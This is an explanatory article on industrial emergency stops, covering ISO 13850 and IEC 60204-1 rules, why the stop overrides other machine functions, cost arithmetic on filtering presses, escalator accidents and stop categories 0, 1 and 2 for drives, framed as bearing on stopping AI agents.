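# Industrial emergency stops: why machine controls may not override them, and what that shows about stopping AI agents

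## What an emergency stop is and which rules govern it

An emergency stop is a control on a dangerous machine that lets a person halt it with one action. Most people know it as a red mushroom-shaped button on a yellow background, but on long installations it is often a rope running beside the machine. Suppose a worker reaches over a moving conveyor to free a jammed box, and the belt pulls their sleeve into the gap at the roller. A colleague a few metres away pulls the rope. The motor loses power, the belt stops, and the switch at the end of the rope stays in its stop position until somebody deliberately releases it. The colleague does not need to know what is on the conveyor or whether a sudden halt will spoil the batch.

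The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes the design rules for emergency stops as ISO 13850. The current edition, *Safety of machinery* (2015), begins with definitions, a few of which are needed to understand the rest of the subject.

The emergency stop function is a machine function that a single human action starts, to avert or reduce hazards to persons, damage to machinery or damage to work in progress. An operator who sees a cutting tool about to hit a steel clamp therefore uses it properly, even if nobody is in danger. The emergency stop device is the control a person operates to start the function. The first edition of the standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996), listed push-buttons, wires, ropes, bars and handles, and in some applications foot pedals without a protective cover. The function also depends on the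 rest of the circuit, so a button in perfect condition won't stop the machine if a power switch further down the circuit has welded shut.

A machine actuator is the power mechanism that produces motion, such as a motor, a solenoid or a hydraulic cylinder. Electrical engineers use "actuator" alone to mean the knob or push-button that a hand moves, which is how EVS's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the Estonian issue of the European standard on the electrical equipment of machines, defines it. A safety function is any machine function whose failure can immediately increase risk. Detecting an open guard is a safety function because someone can reach a moving blade if the switch fails, whereas a failure in the counter that logs finished boxes brings nobody closer to injury. ISO treats the emergency stop function as a safety function, since it forbids designers from letting an emergency stop weaken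 "other safety functions".

ISO defines an emergency situation as a hazardous situation that someone must urgently end or avert. It can arise while the machine is operating normally. The conveyor in the example had no fault and pulled in a sleeve while moving as designed.

### Other ways to stop a machine

Several other controls also bring machines to rest, and the differences lie in who or what starts them and which danger they address.

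Operators use the normal stop at the end of a shift or production run. The European Union's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires manufacturers to fit every machine with a control that brings it safely to a complete stop, and to give that control priority over the start controls. Once the machine has stopped, the energy supply to its actuators must be cut off. If production needs the energy supply to stay on, for instance to hold an axis in position, the law allows an "operational stop", provided the control system monitors and maintains the standstill.

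A protective stop needs no human decision. An interlocking guard, which is a movable cover linked to a switch, must send a stop command whenever it is open and must prevent a start until someone closes it. If a person could reach a blade before it stops turning, a lock must also hold the guard shut until the danger has passed. A light curtain, a row of light beams across an opening, works on the same principle, but the trigger is something such as an arm breaking a beam. For both, the European Union also requires that the machine stop or be unable to start if a component is missing or breaks. An emergency stop, by contrast, requires a person to see the danger and act. This is useful because a person can recognise hazards that no sensor on the machine can detect.

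Emergency switching off disconnects the electrical supply when, for example, someone touches a live conductor, whether or not any part of the machine is moving. An emergency stop has to end dangerous movements and operations, but it may leave terminals inside the control cabinet live. The electrical standard has separate clauses for the two functions and for their devices, along with an explanatory annex.

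Lockout protects people working inside a stopped machine. A maintenance worker opens an isolator, a switch that cuts the machine off from its energy source, and padlocks it. The European Union requires lockable isolators wherever reconnection could endanger someone, or wherever a worker cannot check from every accessible point that the energy is still off. Manufacturers must also provide a safe way to discharge any energy left in the circuits. An emergency stop button does not give this protection, because anyone can release it. Releasing it must not restart the machine, but someone can then do so by pressing the start button. ISO therefore does not count the emergency stop function as a measure against unexpected start-up.

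### A backup to design and guards

Designers work through protective measures in a fixed order, and the emergency stop comes late in it. Under the new Regulation, a manufacturer must first eliminate hazards or minimise them through the design itself, then take protective measures against the remaining risks, and then tell users about any risks that are still left. On the conveyor, a designer might begin by changing the spacing of belt and roller so that nothing can wedge between them. If that is impossible, the next measure is a bolted plate over the gap, followed by the rope. ISO calls the emergency stop function a "complementary protective measure" and prohibits its use as a substitute for safeguards. The 1996 edition called it a "backup measure", and the European Union still uses the word "backup".

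The ranking follows from when each measure acts. A bolted plate keeps the sleeve out of the roller, whereas an emergency stop cannot begin to work until somebody notices the trouble. A diagram in ISO's 1996 edition starts its timeline when a person becomes aware that a stop is necessary. If a belt runs at one metre per second and the colleague takes two seconds to look up, understand and pull the rope, two metres of belt pass over the roller before the stop begins, and the belt needs some further distance to come to rest. A worker who is alone, with one arm trapped, may not reach the rope at all.

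A manufacturer therefore cannot use an emergency stop as a substitute for a guard. It must normally fit the stop even when the guards are good, because guards break and workers sometimes bypass them to clear a jam faster. ISO says the function is meant to avert emergencies arising from "the behaviour of persons or from an unexpected hazardous event", which are the cases the guard's designer did not foresee or could not prevent.

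### Machines that need no emergency stop

ISO exempts two groups. One consists of machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. The European Union has the same exemption and spells out when it applies: an extra device would not shorten the stopping time, or it would not make possible the special measures that the danger calls for. Consider a machine with a heavy flywheel and no brake. If the normal stop already cuts the power at once, the wheel coasts for the same time whichever button the operator presses, and a second button adds nothing. (A brake would change the answer, and the risk assessment has to consider that too.)

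The other exempt group is hand-held machines. A cordless drill stops when the user lets go of the trigger, and a separate button would mean finding another control with a hand that already controls the tool. The wording differs slightly between editions. The 1996 edition exempted hand-held portable machines and hand-guided machines, and the 2015 edition exempted hand-held or hand-operated ones. The Regulation exempts "portable hand-held or hand-guided" machines. The exemption does not cover every machine with a person standing next to it.

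The EU's Machinery Regulation does not apply to cars, aircraft, ships, trains, weapons, or machinery specially built for temporary research use in a laboratory. It also excludes household appliances and information technology equipment that the EU's electrical or radio equipment directives already cover. Cars and aircraft have their own stopping rules, which may not resemble those for conveyors and presses.

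### Who writes the rules

The present standard descends from a European one, EN 418:1992, on which ISO based its 1996 edition. ISO prepared that edition jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets electrical standards. Approval required 75% of the votes cast by national members. A second edition, ISO (2006), followed in November 2006, and a third in 2015. *EN ISO 13850:2015* (2015), from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), is the European version of the third edition and replaced a 2008 version.

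The 1996 edition already required the emergency stop function to override all others, stay in force until someone resets it, and not restart the machine on reset. The later editions kept these central demands and made the text more precise. The 2015 edition defines nine terms, up from three in 1996, including the span of control, which is the part of an installation that a given device stops. ISO's catalogue puts *Safety of machinery* (2015) under periodical review from 15 October 2025. National members use this review to decide whether to confirm, revise or withdraw the standard. In April 2026 the catalogue still listed the 2015 edition as published, with no successor.

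ISO 13850 applies whatever kind of energy drives the machine. For electrical circuits, designers use IEC 60204-1. Its sixth edition, published in 2016, reorganised the clause on control functions, including the requirements for emergency stops. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2021) combines that edition with an amendment, and IEC has decided to leave the contents unchanged until 2027. The two standards refer to each other, but ISO 13850:2015 cites the 2005 edition of IEC 60204-1, which IEC replaced a year later. Under ISO's rule for dated references, only the cited edition applies.

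Europe adopted the 2021 amendment late. According to EVS, the amended European standard, EN 60204-1:2018+A1:2025, became available on 4 April 2025, and national bodies have until 30 April 2028 to withdraw standards that conflict with the amendment. American machine builders work to NFPA 79, the National Fire Protection Association's electrical standard for industrial machinery. American and IEC practice have much in common, but IEC lists points on which US practice differs from its text. Most concern wiring, such as a 120-volt limit on alternating-current control circuits.

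None of these documents is itself a law, and IEC describes its publications as recommendations. In Europe, the legal duty comes from the Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC, which member states had to write into national law and which applies until 19 January 2027. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces it from 20 January 2027 and binds manufacturers directly, though dealers may go on selling machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the Directive before that day. Under both acts, if the European Commission has published a standard's reference for this purpose, a machine that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

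EU lawmakers adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* on 8 July 2026 to simplify the rules on artificial intelligence, and it also amends the Machinery Regulation. According to a UK Government memorandum, requirements for machines with high-risk AI will now come through the machinery law, and the Commission must write them into Annex III by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Annex III contains the emergency stop clause, so any change to the clause would appear there, but the amendment is no sign that the clause itself will change. For now, EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a commentary from a French body concerned with occupational risks, describes the existing health and safety requirements as fully applicable. A paper for the Northern Ireland Assembly on the amendment still gives 20 January 2027 as the Machinery Regulation's starting date.

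Committees sort machinery standards into three types, which affects how far any general statement about emergency stops can be trusted. Type A standards give basic concepts for all machinery. The main one is ISO 12100, on risk assessment. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy, reports that the European standards bodies voted against a draft revision meant to align it with the new Regulation. Type B standards, such as ISO 13850, deal with one safety aspect or one kind of safeguard across many machines. Type C standards set detailed requirements for a particular machine or group of machines, as ISO 10218 does for industrial robots.

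A type C standard prevails where it differs from a type A or type B standard. In 1996 ISO wrote only that the requirements of a dedicated product standard "may take precedence", but under the 2015 edition they do. A committee writing for one class of machine can therefore depart from the general emergency stop rule, so a designer who has read only ISO 13850 does not yet know the rule for a given press or robot. In Europe, however, the essential requirements in Annex III are mandatory whatever a standard contains, and manufacturers may fall short of them only where the state of the art makes full compliance impossible.

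## Why the stop overrides every other function

In clause 4.1.1.2 of the 2015 edition, ISO requires that the emergency stop function "shall override all other functions and operations in all operating modes of the machine" and be available and working at all times. Pressing the button therefore ends an automatic cleaning cycle on a bottling line, even halfway through, and stops a robot that a technician is moving at crawling speed with a hand-held control. A programmer may not give any production task priority over the emergency stop, however much the interruption costs.

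Most of this was already in the 1996 edition, in which ISO gave the emergency stop function priority over "all other functions in all operating modes". ISO added the requirement of constant availability in 2006. It matters because priority has no effect if someone has disabled the emergency stop. Under the 1996 text, no start command could take effect before the reset, but since 2006 the ban has covered only "those operations stopped" by the emergency stop. On a large installation, a device may stop only the machines in its own span of control. Read literally, the 1996 wording would also have kept a conveyor at the far end of the hall from starting.

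All three editions limit the override. The 1996 and 2006 editions do not allow the emergency stop to impair facilities for releasing trapped persons. The 2015 edition widens this to "other protective functions", such as the release of trapped persons and fire suppression. If two rollers pinned a worker's hand and the emergency stop disabled the control that moves them apart, the worker would stay pinned. A stop that cut power to every motor in a machine might also shut off the pump that feeds its sprinklers.

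Strictly speaking, the emergency stop overrides whatever the machine does for production and leaves in place whatever protects people. The designer decides beforehand which functions survive a press, so the controller does not assess during an emergency whether a particular stop is wise.

The European Union builds the same priority into its rules on operating modes. Under section 1.2.5 of Annex III to the Machinery Regulation, the mode that somebody selects overrides all other modes "with the exception of the emergency stop". Many machines have a setting mode, in which a technician works with a guard open and so without the interlock that would normally stop the blade. The selector must then do four things at once:

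- disable all other modes;
- let dangerous functions run only while somebody keeps holding a control;
- allow them only under reduced-risk conditions;
- prevent anything that touches the machine's sensors from setting off a dangerous movement.

If a machine cannot meet all four conditions, the selector must activate other measures that make the working area safe. The emergency stop keeps its priority throughout, and it matters more than usual in this mode because some other protection is off.

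The Regulation also requires that, on a machine with several control positions, using one must lock out the others, except for stop controls and emergency stops. A technician inside a robot cell can therefore be the only person able to move the robot, while a colleague at the panel outside can still stop it. It also requires that nothing prevent a machine from stopping once somebody has given the stop command, even if the power supply or the communication network fails. Designers meet these requirements mostly with circuits that the production software cannot block.

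### Who weighs the effects

The 2006 edition added a requirement that was not in the 1996 edition: designers must build the emergency stop so that the decision to use it "does not require the machine operator to consider the resultant effects". ISO's foreword to the 2006 edition lists two significant changes, manual reset and mechanical latching, but does not mention this one. In 2015 ISO moved the requirement to its own clause, 4.1.1.6, and dropped the words "machine operator", so it now plainly covers a cleaner or visitor who happens to be nearest the button.

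The clause requires designers to make sure that pressing the stop has no effect bad enough to give a person a good reason to hold back. It doesn't claim that pressing the stop has no effects at all.

Some grinding machines hold a steel block in place with an electromagnet, known as a magnetic chuck. Suppose the operator sees a crack in the grinding wheel. If the emergency stop cut all power, the magnet would let go while the wheel was still spinning, and the wheel could throw the block across the workshop. An operator who knew this would have less than a second to choose between the two dangers. ISO therefore notes that magnetic chucks and braking devices may have to keep running after the stop is pressed. The designer decides this in advance, with time to test the decision, along with how hard the machine brakes, how it loses power and in what order its parts shut down. Since 2006, all of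 this has had to happen without further human intervention.

The clause moves most of the judgment to the design stage. The designer weighs the consequences of stopping in every state the machine can be in, the person at the machine judges only whether there is a danger, and the machine does not decide at run time whether to obey. The European Union applies the same division to machines with self-evolving behaviour, which change their own rules or settings as they learn. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules if that could lead to a dangerous situation.

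The drawback is that the designer's compromise also applies to cases that might have deserved a different answer. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of stopping powers from escalators to AI agents, describes this problem on an escalator. For ordinary halts, a "glide stop" brings the steps gently to rest, within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres) on the escalators of Washington's metro. The emergency stop acts immediately, and the jolt can injure riders. Somebody who sees a caught shoelace on a crowded escalator might reasonably think that the jolt is the greater danger. The designer has already decided otherwise, because a bystander has only a few seconds and a partial view and does not know how the machine brakes.

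Letting the stop override every other function makes sense only where stopping is safe, or nearly so, in almost every state of the machine. This is usually true of conveyors, lathes and packing lines, but often not of chemical plants, where a sudden halt can itself cause a chemical release.

### Three arguments and their limits

One argument for the override is that the control system may itself be what has failed. ISO's definition of an emergency situation includes a failure of "any part of the machine", which covers the ordinary control system. If that system could block a stop, a faulty controller could sometimes prevent people from switching it off.

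Machines do go wrong in ways that a person notices. CBS News reported that an escalator at Boston's Back Bay station began running backwards with people on it. One of the passengers found and pressed the red button, and ambulances took nine people away. Technical Safety BC, the safety regulator in British Columbia, investigated another escalator, where a piece of track had probably come loose inside and damaged the steps. The investigators were certain that a passer-by had limited the damage by pressing the emergency stop.

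This argument shows only that the component under suspicion must not control the stop. An engineer could still put a check on the stop in a separate computer with its own sensors and power supply, and ruling that out would require a different argument.

The stop overrides every other function partly because sensors miss some dangers. In May 2026 a rider in a Washington metro station tried to take a pushcart up an escalator, lost control of it and fell backwards down the steps. According to WMSC's *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026), a report by the safety commission that oversees the metro, the station manager shut the escalators down about 57 seconds later, and no apparent defect played a role. The escalator was carrying a load upwards at its normal speed, as designed. If a separate computer had allowed the stop only when an instrument confirmed the danger, it would have found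 nothing wrong and blocked a stop that the rider needed.

People misread dangers too. In 2014, as Perez recounts, high-pressure alarms sounded in the control room of a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas. The staff attributed them to a familiar problem with condensate in the pipes, but the pressure came from liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. The accident is evidence against defending the override on the grounds that people see better than instruments.

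The rule does not depend on that claim, because an emergency stop adds a way of stopping without taking any away. ISO forbids it to impair other safety functions. A light curtain or the operator can each stop the press when the other has missed a danger. Together they miss fewer dangers than either would alone, but they also cause more needless stops.

Checking also takes time and, as on the conveyor, the extra distance travelled is speed multiplied by delay. For a person in the path of a moving part, the speed at which it arrives matters more than the extra distance. For example, a carriage moving at 2 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 4 metres per second every second, needs half a metre to stop. A person is standing exactly half a metre away when somebody presses the button.

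| Delay before braking starts | Extra travel | Speed on reaching the person |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 (it stops just short) |
| 0.01 s | 2 cm | 0.4 m/s |
| 0.1 s | 20 cm | 1.3 m/s |
| 0.25 s | 50 cm | 2 m/s (full speed) |
| 2 s | 4 m | 2 m/s (full speed) |

A delay of a tenth of a second turns a near miss into a blow with 40% of the carriage's full energy, so a two-second prompt asking whether the operator is sure would be useless in this example. But the time argument is weak against a fast check. Software can compare a few signals within a hundredth of a second, and the designer could recover those two centimetres with slightly stronger brakes. The person who pressed the stop probably needed a second or more just to notice the danger. The time argument therefore rules out confirmation prompts, calls to a supervisor and queries to a distant server, but not a quick automatic filter.

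### What a filter would have to achieve

The case against the quick filter rests on the cost of its mistakes, which simple arithmetic can show. Suppose an engineer puts a filter between the button and the motor. It looks at each press and blocks the ones that seem mistaken. Five quantities decide whether the filter is worth having:

- *q* is the share of presses that are mistaken;
- *F* is the cost of a needless stop;
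- *M* is the cost of blocking a real one;
- *β* is the share of mistaken presses that the filter catches;
- *α* is the share of real presses that it wrongly blocks.

Without the filter, mistaken presses cost *qF* per press on average. With it, the needless stops that remain cost *q*(1 − *β*)*F*, and the blocked emergencies cost (1 − *q*)*αM*. The filter pays only if the second total is lower than the first:

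*q*(1 − *β*)*F* + (1 − *q*)*αM* < *qF*

Rearranged, this becomes:

*α* < *qβF* / ((1 − *q*)*M*)

As an example with invented figures, suppose nine presses in ten are mistaken (*q* = 0.9) and the filter blocks 95% of those (*β* = 0.95). A needless stop costs 2,000 in lost production, and a blocked emergency stop costs 5,000,000, roughly what a severe injury might cost in medical care, compensation and legal claims. The filter then saves money only if it blocks fewer than about 0.34% of real presses (*α*), or about 1 in 290.

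The filter can lose more by blocking one real emergency stop than it saves by preventing hundreds of needless ones. If 900 of 1,000 presses are mistaken and the filter prevents 855 of the resulting stops, it saves 1.71 million. If it also blocks just one of the 100 real presses, it loses 5 million.

This result depends mostly on the ratio of the two costs and the share of presses that are real, and barely on how well the filter catches mistaken presses. The following table changes one assumption at a time.

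| Changed assumption | *α* must be below | Real presses per permitted error |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.34% | about 290 |
| the filter catches every mistaken press | 0.36% | about 280 |
| half of all presses are mistaken | 0.04% | about 2,600 |
| 99% of presses are mistaken | 3.8% | about 27 |
| a needless stop costs 200,000 | 34% | about 3 |
| a blocked emergency costs only 20,000 | 86% | about 1.2 |

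The conclusion therefore reverses in some cases. A mediocre filter can be worth using if pranksters press the button all day or if every stop spoils an expensive batch. The last row describes presses that protect only property, where a filter may be sensible even if it sometimes lets a cutting tool break. With the original values of *q* and *β*, once a blocked emergency costs less than about 8.6 times as much as a needless stop, the filter would be worth using even if it blocked every real press. The owner of such a machine would be better off without the button. Stops that can hurt people, such as one that jolts a crowded escalator, also favor a filter because they raise *F*.

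The formula also overstates the filter's value because it leaves out delay. Suppose the filter never blocks a real press but slows each one down. With the original figures, the filter costs more than it saves if the delay adds more than 17,100, on average, to the cost of a real emergency. That is about a third of one percent of the cost of an emergency in which the filter blocks the stop.

Measuring *α* is a harder problem. To be 95% confident that it lies below 0.34%, a tester would need to see the filter pass about 875 real presses in a row without an error. If nine presses in ten are mistaken, that means collecting nearly 9,000 presses, more than most factories will see in the life of a machine. The tester could stage emergencies instead, but the emergency stop exists largely for emergencies nobody thought of. A filter could pass every rehearsed case and still fail on the shirt, the scarf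 or the pushcart, because its signals don't distinguish them from normal running.

An engineer could accept all this and still argue for a filter on a particular machine with well-measured costs and a long record of false presses. The override rule gives up the gains from such a filter, but it doesn't require those measurements. It is the better choice for most machines that can maim somebody. The case for it is weakest for machines that are expensive or dangerous to stop and have few real emergencies.

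### When nobody presses

The inequality covers only cases in which somebody presses the button. If nobody presses it in an emergency, the harm is as great as if the controls had blocked the stop, and giving the stop priority over other functions does not help the victim.

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey, a 40-year-old father of two, fell near the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. The escalator caught his clothing and pulled his shirt tight around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, but none pressed the marked stop button, and the escalator ran until a transit employee stopped it at 5:21. He died ten days later. *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*, in Elevator World, reports that about twelve people walked past and that the first emergency call came at roughly 18 minutes.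 In *Escalator accident*, a news report on the footage, Braddish counts more than a dozen passers-by, one of whom appears to watch briefly before turning away.

In July the same escalator trapped another rider. According to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026), the rider's clothing got stuck near the bottom, and the person directly ahead pressed the emergency stop. The rider injured a hand. Perez estimates that it took about two minutes for the escalator to be stopped.

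Both accidents happened on the same escalator, with the same stop button. Between them, the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs the station, launched a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. Elevator World's *MBTA Escalator's Incident Resulting in Man's Death Sees Second Mishap* (2026) reports that after the July accident the MBTA praised the rider who pressed the button and repeated that any member of the public may do so. Two accidents are too few to show whether the campaign prompted that rider to act, and the circumstances also differed. Many of the riders who passed McCluskey were on a parallel staircase, and it was before dawn. The rider who helped in July was standing on the same escalator, a few steps away.

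Indifference explains the events of February badly. Perez cites a study of surveillance footage by Richard Philpot and colleagues, which found that at least one bystander steps in during nine out of ten public conflicts. Arguments and fights differ from accidents with machines, so the figure does not carry over directly. But at Davis, too, two riders pulled at McCluskey for a moment before moving on. They were willing to touch a stranger but did not think of the button. People pull when somebody is stuck, but to press the button they have to know that the escalator has one, where it is and that they are allowed to use it.

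Washington's transit authority at first left the stop buttons on its escalators unadvertised, because officials feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs in 1989, after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026), a notice about a neighbouring station on the same line as Davis, tells riders to note where the buttons are as they approach an escalator.

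Workers are a different case because they usually know where the button is, so they must hesitate for other reasons. Pilots are a useful comparison. An approach to landing is unstable when the aircraft's speed, height or rate of descent is outside set limits, and the pilot is then supposed to break off and go around. Perez cites a 2017 project by Tzvetomir Blajev and William Curtis for the Flight Safety Foundation, which found that pilots go around in only about 3% of unstable approaches. Pilots are trained and have both full authority and a written duty to stop. The aviation industry has responded with automatic warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

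A pilot who goes around uses time and fuel and may have to explain the decision, all to avoid a crash that might not have happened. Most unstable approaches presumably end in an ordinary landing, so pilots learn that carrying on is fine. The same thing could happen on a factory floor, although figures on pilots cannot show how often it does. A worker who stops a production line loses output that a supervisor will notice, while an accident that the stop prevented leaves no trace.

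Clause 4.1.1.6 means operators need not worry about what the stop will do to the machine, but they may still fear what the foreman will say. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California required refinery employers to guarantee every employee the authority to recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and the qualified operator in charge the authority to order one. These guarantees are weaker than an emergency stop, which needs nobody's agreement, but they do address the fear of overstepping.

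Two European Union requirements help people who have already decided to act. Control devices must be placed so that people can operate them safely "without hesitation or loss of time", and emergency stop devices must withstand considerable force, since a frightened person may hit them hard.

### Presses by mistake or mischief

A button that anybody can press at any moment will sometimes stop the machine for no good reason, such as when an elbow catches it, a trolley bumps it, or a curious teenager presses it. These presses are *q* in the arithmetic above, and designers can reduce them without putting anything between the button and the motor.

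One mechanical remedy is a protective shroud, a raised collar or similar barrier that makes the button harder to press by accident. A shroud does not delay the signal, but it can still cause missed emergencies if it gets in the way of a gloved hand or an open palm. ISO has guarded against this from the start. In 1996 it included a note that measures against inadvertent operation should not impair accessibility, and in 2006 it moved the point into the clause itself. The 2015 edition defines the shroud and has a separate clause on preventing unintended actuation. Designers therefore have to prevent accidental presses without making the button hard to press in an emergency.

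A shroud doesn't stop someone who means to press the button, so deliberate misuse is usually punished afterwards. Under London's railway byelaws, people can be fined for stopping an escalator except in an emergency, or for activating any emergency system "without reasonable cause". A 1933 railway rule book prescribed an alarm handle labelled "PENALTY £5 for improper use". Fines have not ended the misuse. Greater Anglia, a train operator in the east of England, recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, with more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes per use.

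On a machine that can injure people, fining misuse of the stop has a clear advantage over filtering presses. The stop takes effect at once, whoever presses it and for whatever reason, and whether the press was justified can be decided after everybody is safe. But a fine can also discourage honest people from pressing, depending on how the rule is worded. A ban on pressing "without reasonable cause" allows for sensible mistakes, while a rule that permits stopping only in an emergency gives an unsure rider some reason to hesitate.

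Enforcement is also difficult with a public button, because somebody has to catch the person who pressed it. Perez points to two American decisions from 1997, *Holzhauer v. Saks* and *Tinder v. Nordstrom*, in which the courts refused to infer from an escalator accident alone that the store was at fault. When anyone present can stop the machine, it may be impossible to trace a harmful stop to the person responsible, and a rider thrown down the steps by the jolt may have nobody to sue.

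## Stop categories: how the machine comes to rest

How hard an escalator jolts its riders depends on the way it stops, and designers have three ways to choose from. IEC 60204-1, the electrical standard for machines, calls them stop categories 0, 1 and 2. The numbers do not rank them by safety. They describe what happens to the power that feeds the machine actuators. JVL, a maker of servo motors, quotes the definitions in one of its manuals, and they come down to this:

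| Category | While the machine slows | Once it is at rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | power goes at once | no power |
| 1 | power stays on, and the control system slows the machine | power goes |
| 2 | power stays on, and the control system slows the machine | power stays on |

IEC calls category 0 an "uncontrolled stop", meaning nothing regulates how the machine slows. It coasts, or a mechanical brake stops it. After a category 2 stop, the motor stays energised and the control system monitors its position, as Lenze's *Stop-categories (EN 60204)* explains. American builders use the same three categories, according to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*.

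ISO describes a second, mechanical way to carry out a category 0 stop, which is to disconnect the dangerous part from its motor and brake it if necessary. On a press, the ram could crush a hand. If the press stores energy in a flywheel, a clutch can release the ram and a brake can hold it, though the flywheel may keep spinning for minutes.

### A drum that takes minutes to stop

The choice between categories 0 and 1 can make a large difference. For example, an industrial drum might have a moment of inertia, or resistance to changes in rotation speed, of 5 kg m². It turns at 1,500 revolutions per minute (rpm), or 157 radians per second, and friction in its bearings produces a torque of 5 N m. Dividing the torque by the inertia shows that friction slows the drum by 1 radian per second every second.

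In a category 0 stop, only friction slows the drum. The drum loses 5 / 5 = 1 radian per second every second, so it takes 157 seconds to stop and makes nearly 2,000 more turns. In a category 1 stop, the drive (the electronic unit that feeds the motor) adds 100 N m of braking. The drum then loses 105 / 5 = 21 radians per second every second and stops in about 7.5 seconds, after about 94 turns.

Under category 0, the drum is therefore still close to full speed if someone reaches in straight after pressing the button. Braking it in 7.5 seconds needs suitable equipment, because nearly all of its roughly 62 kilojoules of energy has to pass through the drive in that time, either into a resistor that turns it into heat or back into the mains. A drive that can't pass the energy on may shut itself down and leave the drum to coast.

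### When the drive is the part that failed

The operator may have pressed the button because the drive had started to speed up the drum. In that case, a category 1 stop relies on the faulty drive to brake the drum, while a category 0 stop only requires that the drive's power can be cut.

Category 1 limits this reliance by ending with a power cut that the drive's braking cannot postpone. In the simplest version, a timer starts with the stop command and the motor loses its torque when the time runs out. SEW-Eurodrive's *SS1-t*, a page of the drive maker's documentation, states that this version does not monitor whether the motor is slowing. If a drive fault keeps the motor from stopping, the motor still loses power at the preset time. Danfoss' *STO and SS1 Safety Functions* describes the timer as a separate safety relay outside the drive, so a fault in the braking software does not stop the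 timer.

Suppose the designer sets the drum's timer to 9 seconds, which is 1.5 seconds longer than the normal braking time. The table compares several faults. The last column is for a drum that also has a mechanical brake, which applies 100 N m as soon as the power goes off.

| Type of stop and state of the drive | Speed at the power cut | Time to standstill, no mechanical brake | Time to standstill, with mechanical brake |
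|---|---|---|---|
| category 0, any state | 1,500 rpm | 157 s | 7.5 s |
| category 1, drive brakes normally | 0 | 7.5 s | 7.5 s |
| category 1, drive gives no torque | about 1,410 rpm | 157 s | 16 s |
| category 1, drive holds full speed | 1,500 rpm | 166 s | 16.5 s |
| category 1, drive accelerates with 100 N m | about 3,130 rpm | 337 s | 25 s |

Without a mechanical brake, category 1 is probably the better choice. If the drive fails to brake but doesn't speed the drum up, the drum takes as long to stop as it would have under category 0. With a mechanical brake, category 1 loses its advantage, because category 0 stops the drum just as fast without the risk of a faulty drive accelerating it. The last row assumes a severe fault, since most drives have a speed limit. But if the fault also defeated that limit, the drum would reach more than twice its original speed and over four times its original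 energy before the timer cut the power. The timer should therefore run no longer than normal braking requires.

Robot makers face the same choice. On the controller described in ABB's *Product manual* (2018), a category 1 stop uses the robot's own motors to brake and removes the power after about one second. The factory setting, which buyers can change, is category 1 for protective stops, such as when a person breaks a light beam, but category 0 for the emergency stop. The drum example suggests a reason. The robot is usually working properly when someone breaks a light beam, but a person who presses the emergency stop may have just seen it do something wrong.

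### Safe torque off and safe stop 1

Modern drives have built-in functions for these stops, defined in IEC 61800-5-2, a standard for adjustable-speed drives. Its second edition (IEC, 2016) replaced one from 2007. According to IEC, engineers used to be reluctant to accept electronic devices in safety functions because no standard existed for judging how reliable they were.

Safe torque off is the drive's version of category 0. According to Schneider Electric's *Functional Safety Terminology*, it prevents "force-producing power" from reaching the motor. A drive turns a motor by switching transistors in a precise pattern that produces a rotating magnetic field. Safe torque off blocks the switching signals, so the field collapses and the motor can no longer produce torque. The mains voltage stays on the drive, which Schneider Electric's *Definitions* lists as an advantage because the machine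 needs no external power switches and responds faster.

Safe torque off does not brake the load, so the load can keep moving or even speed up if gravity or another force besides the motor is driving it. Schneider Electric describes the function's purpose as helping to prevent an unintended start.

Safe stop 1 corresponds to category 1 because the drive brakes first and safe torque off follows. The standard defines three variants of safe stop 1, which differ in how closely the safety function monitors the braking.

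- SS1-d controls the rate of slowing within set limits and removes the torque once the speed has fallen below a set value.
- SS1-r monitors the rate of slowing within set limits and removes the torque at the same point.
- SS1-t starts the braking and removes the torque after a preset time, whether or not the machine has slowed.

On the drum, SS1-r would detect a faulty drive much sooner than the 9-second timer. Suppose the designer lets the speed exceed the planned braking curve by at most 10 radians per second, or about 95 rpm. A drive that accelerates the drum passes this limit after a quarter of a second, at roughly 1,550 rpm, and one that fails to brake passes it after half a second. Pilz's *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2* notes that exceeding a limit triggers a predefined reaction, which for a failed braking ramp is normally safe torque off. Without that reaction, SS1-r would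 never remove the torque from a drum that did not slow, because it otherwise does so only once the drum has slowed to a set speed.

Monitoring the deceleration requires a trustworthy speed measurement, while SS1-t needs only a clock. Neither variant replaces the lost braking, so a drum without a mechanical brake still coasts for more than two and a half minutes once the torque is gone.

### Why an emergency stop may not leave the power on

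ISO allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. Category 2 is common for normal stops, such as when a cutting head must hold its exact position between two operations. But it leaves the drive connected and able to restart the motor, and people often reach into a machine as soon as it stops to free someone who is caught.

If the drum stopped under category 2 and a fault then applied a torque of 100 N m, the drum would turn about 5 degrees in the first tenth of a second and reach roughly 180 rpm after one second. Someone untangling a sleeve from it would have no time to press the button again.

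A drive can guard against unwanted movement by using safe stop 2, which Pilz matches to category 2. The drive monitors the motor while it is stopped under power and can remove the torque if it moves. The motor might then move only a few degrees. Canada accepts category 2 for emergency stops in its standard CSA C22.2 No. 301, according to *Stop Categories*, an article on machine safety. The general ban is therefore a precaution rather than a technical necessity.

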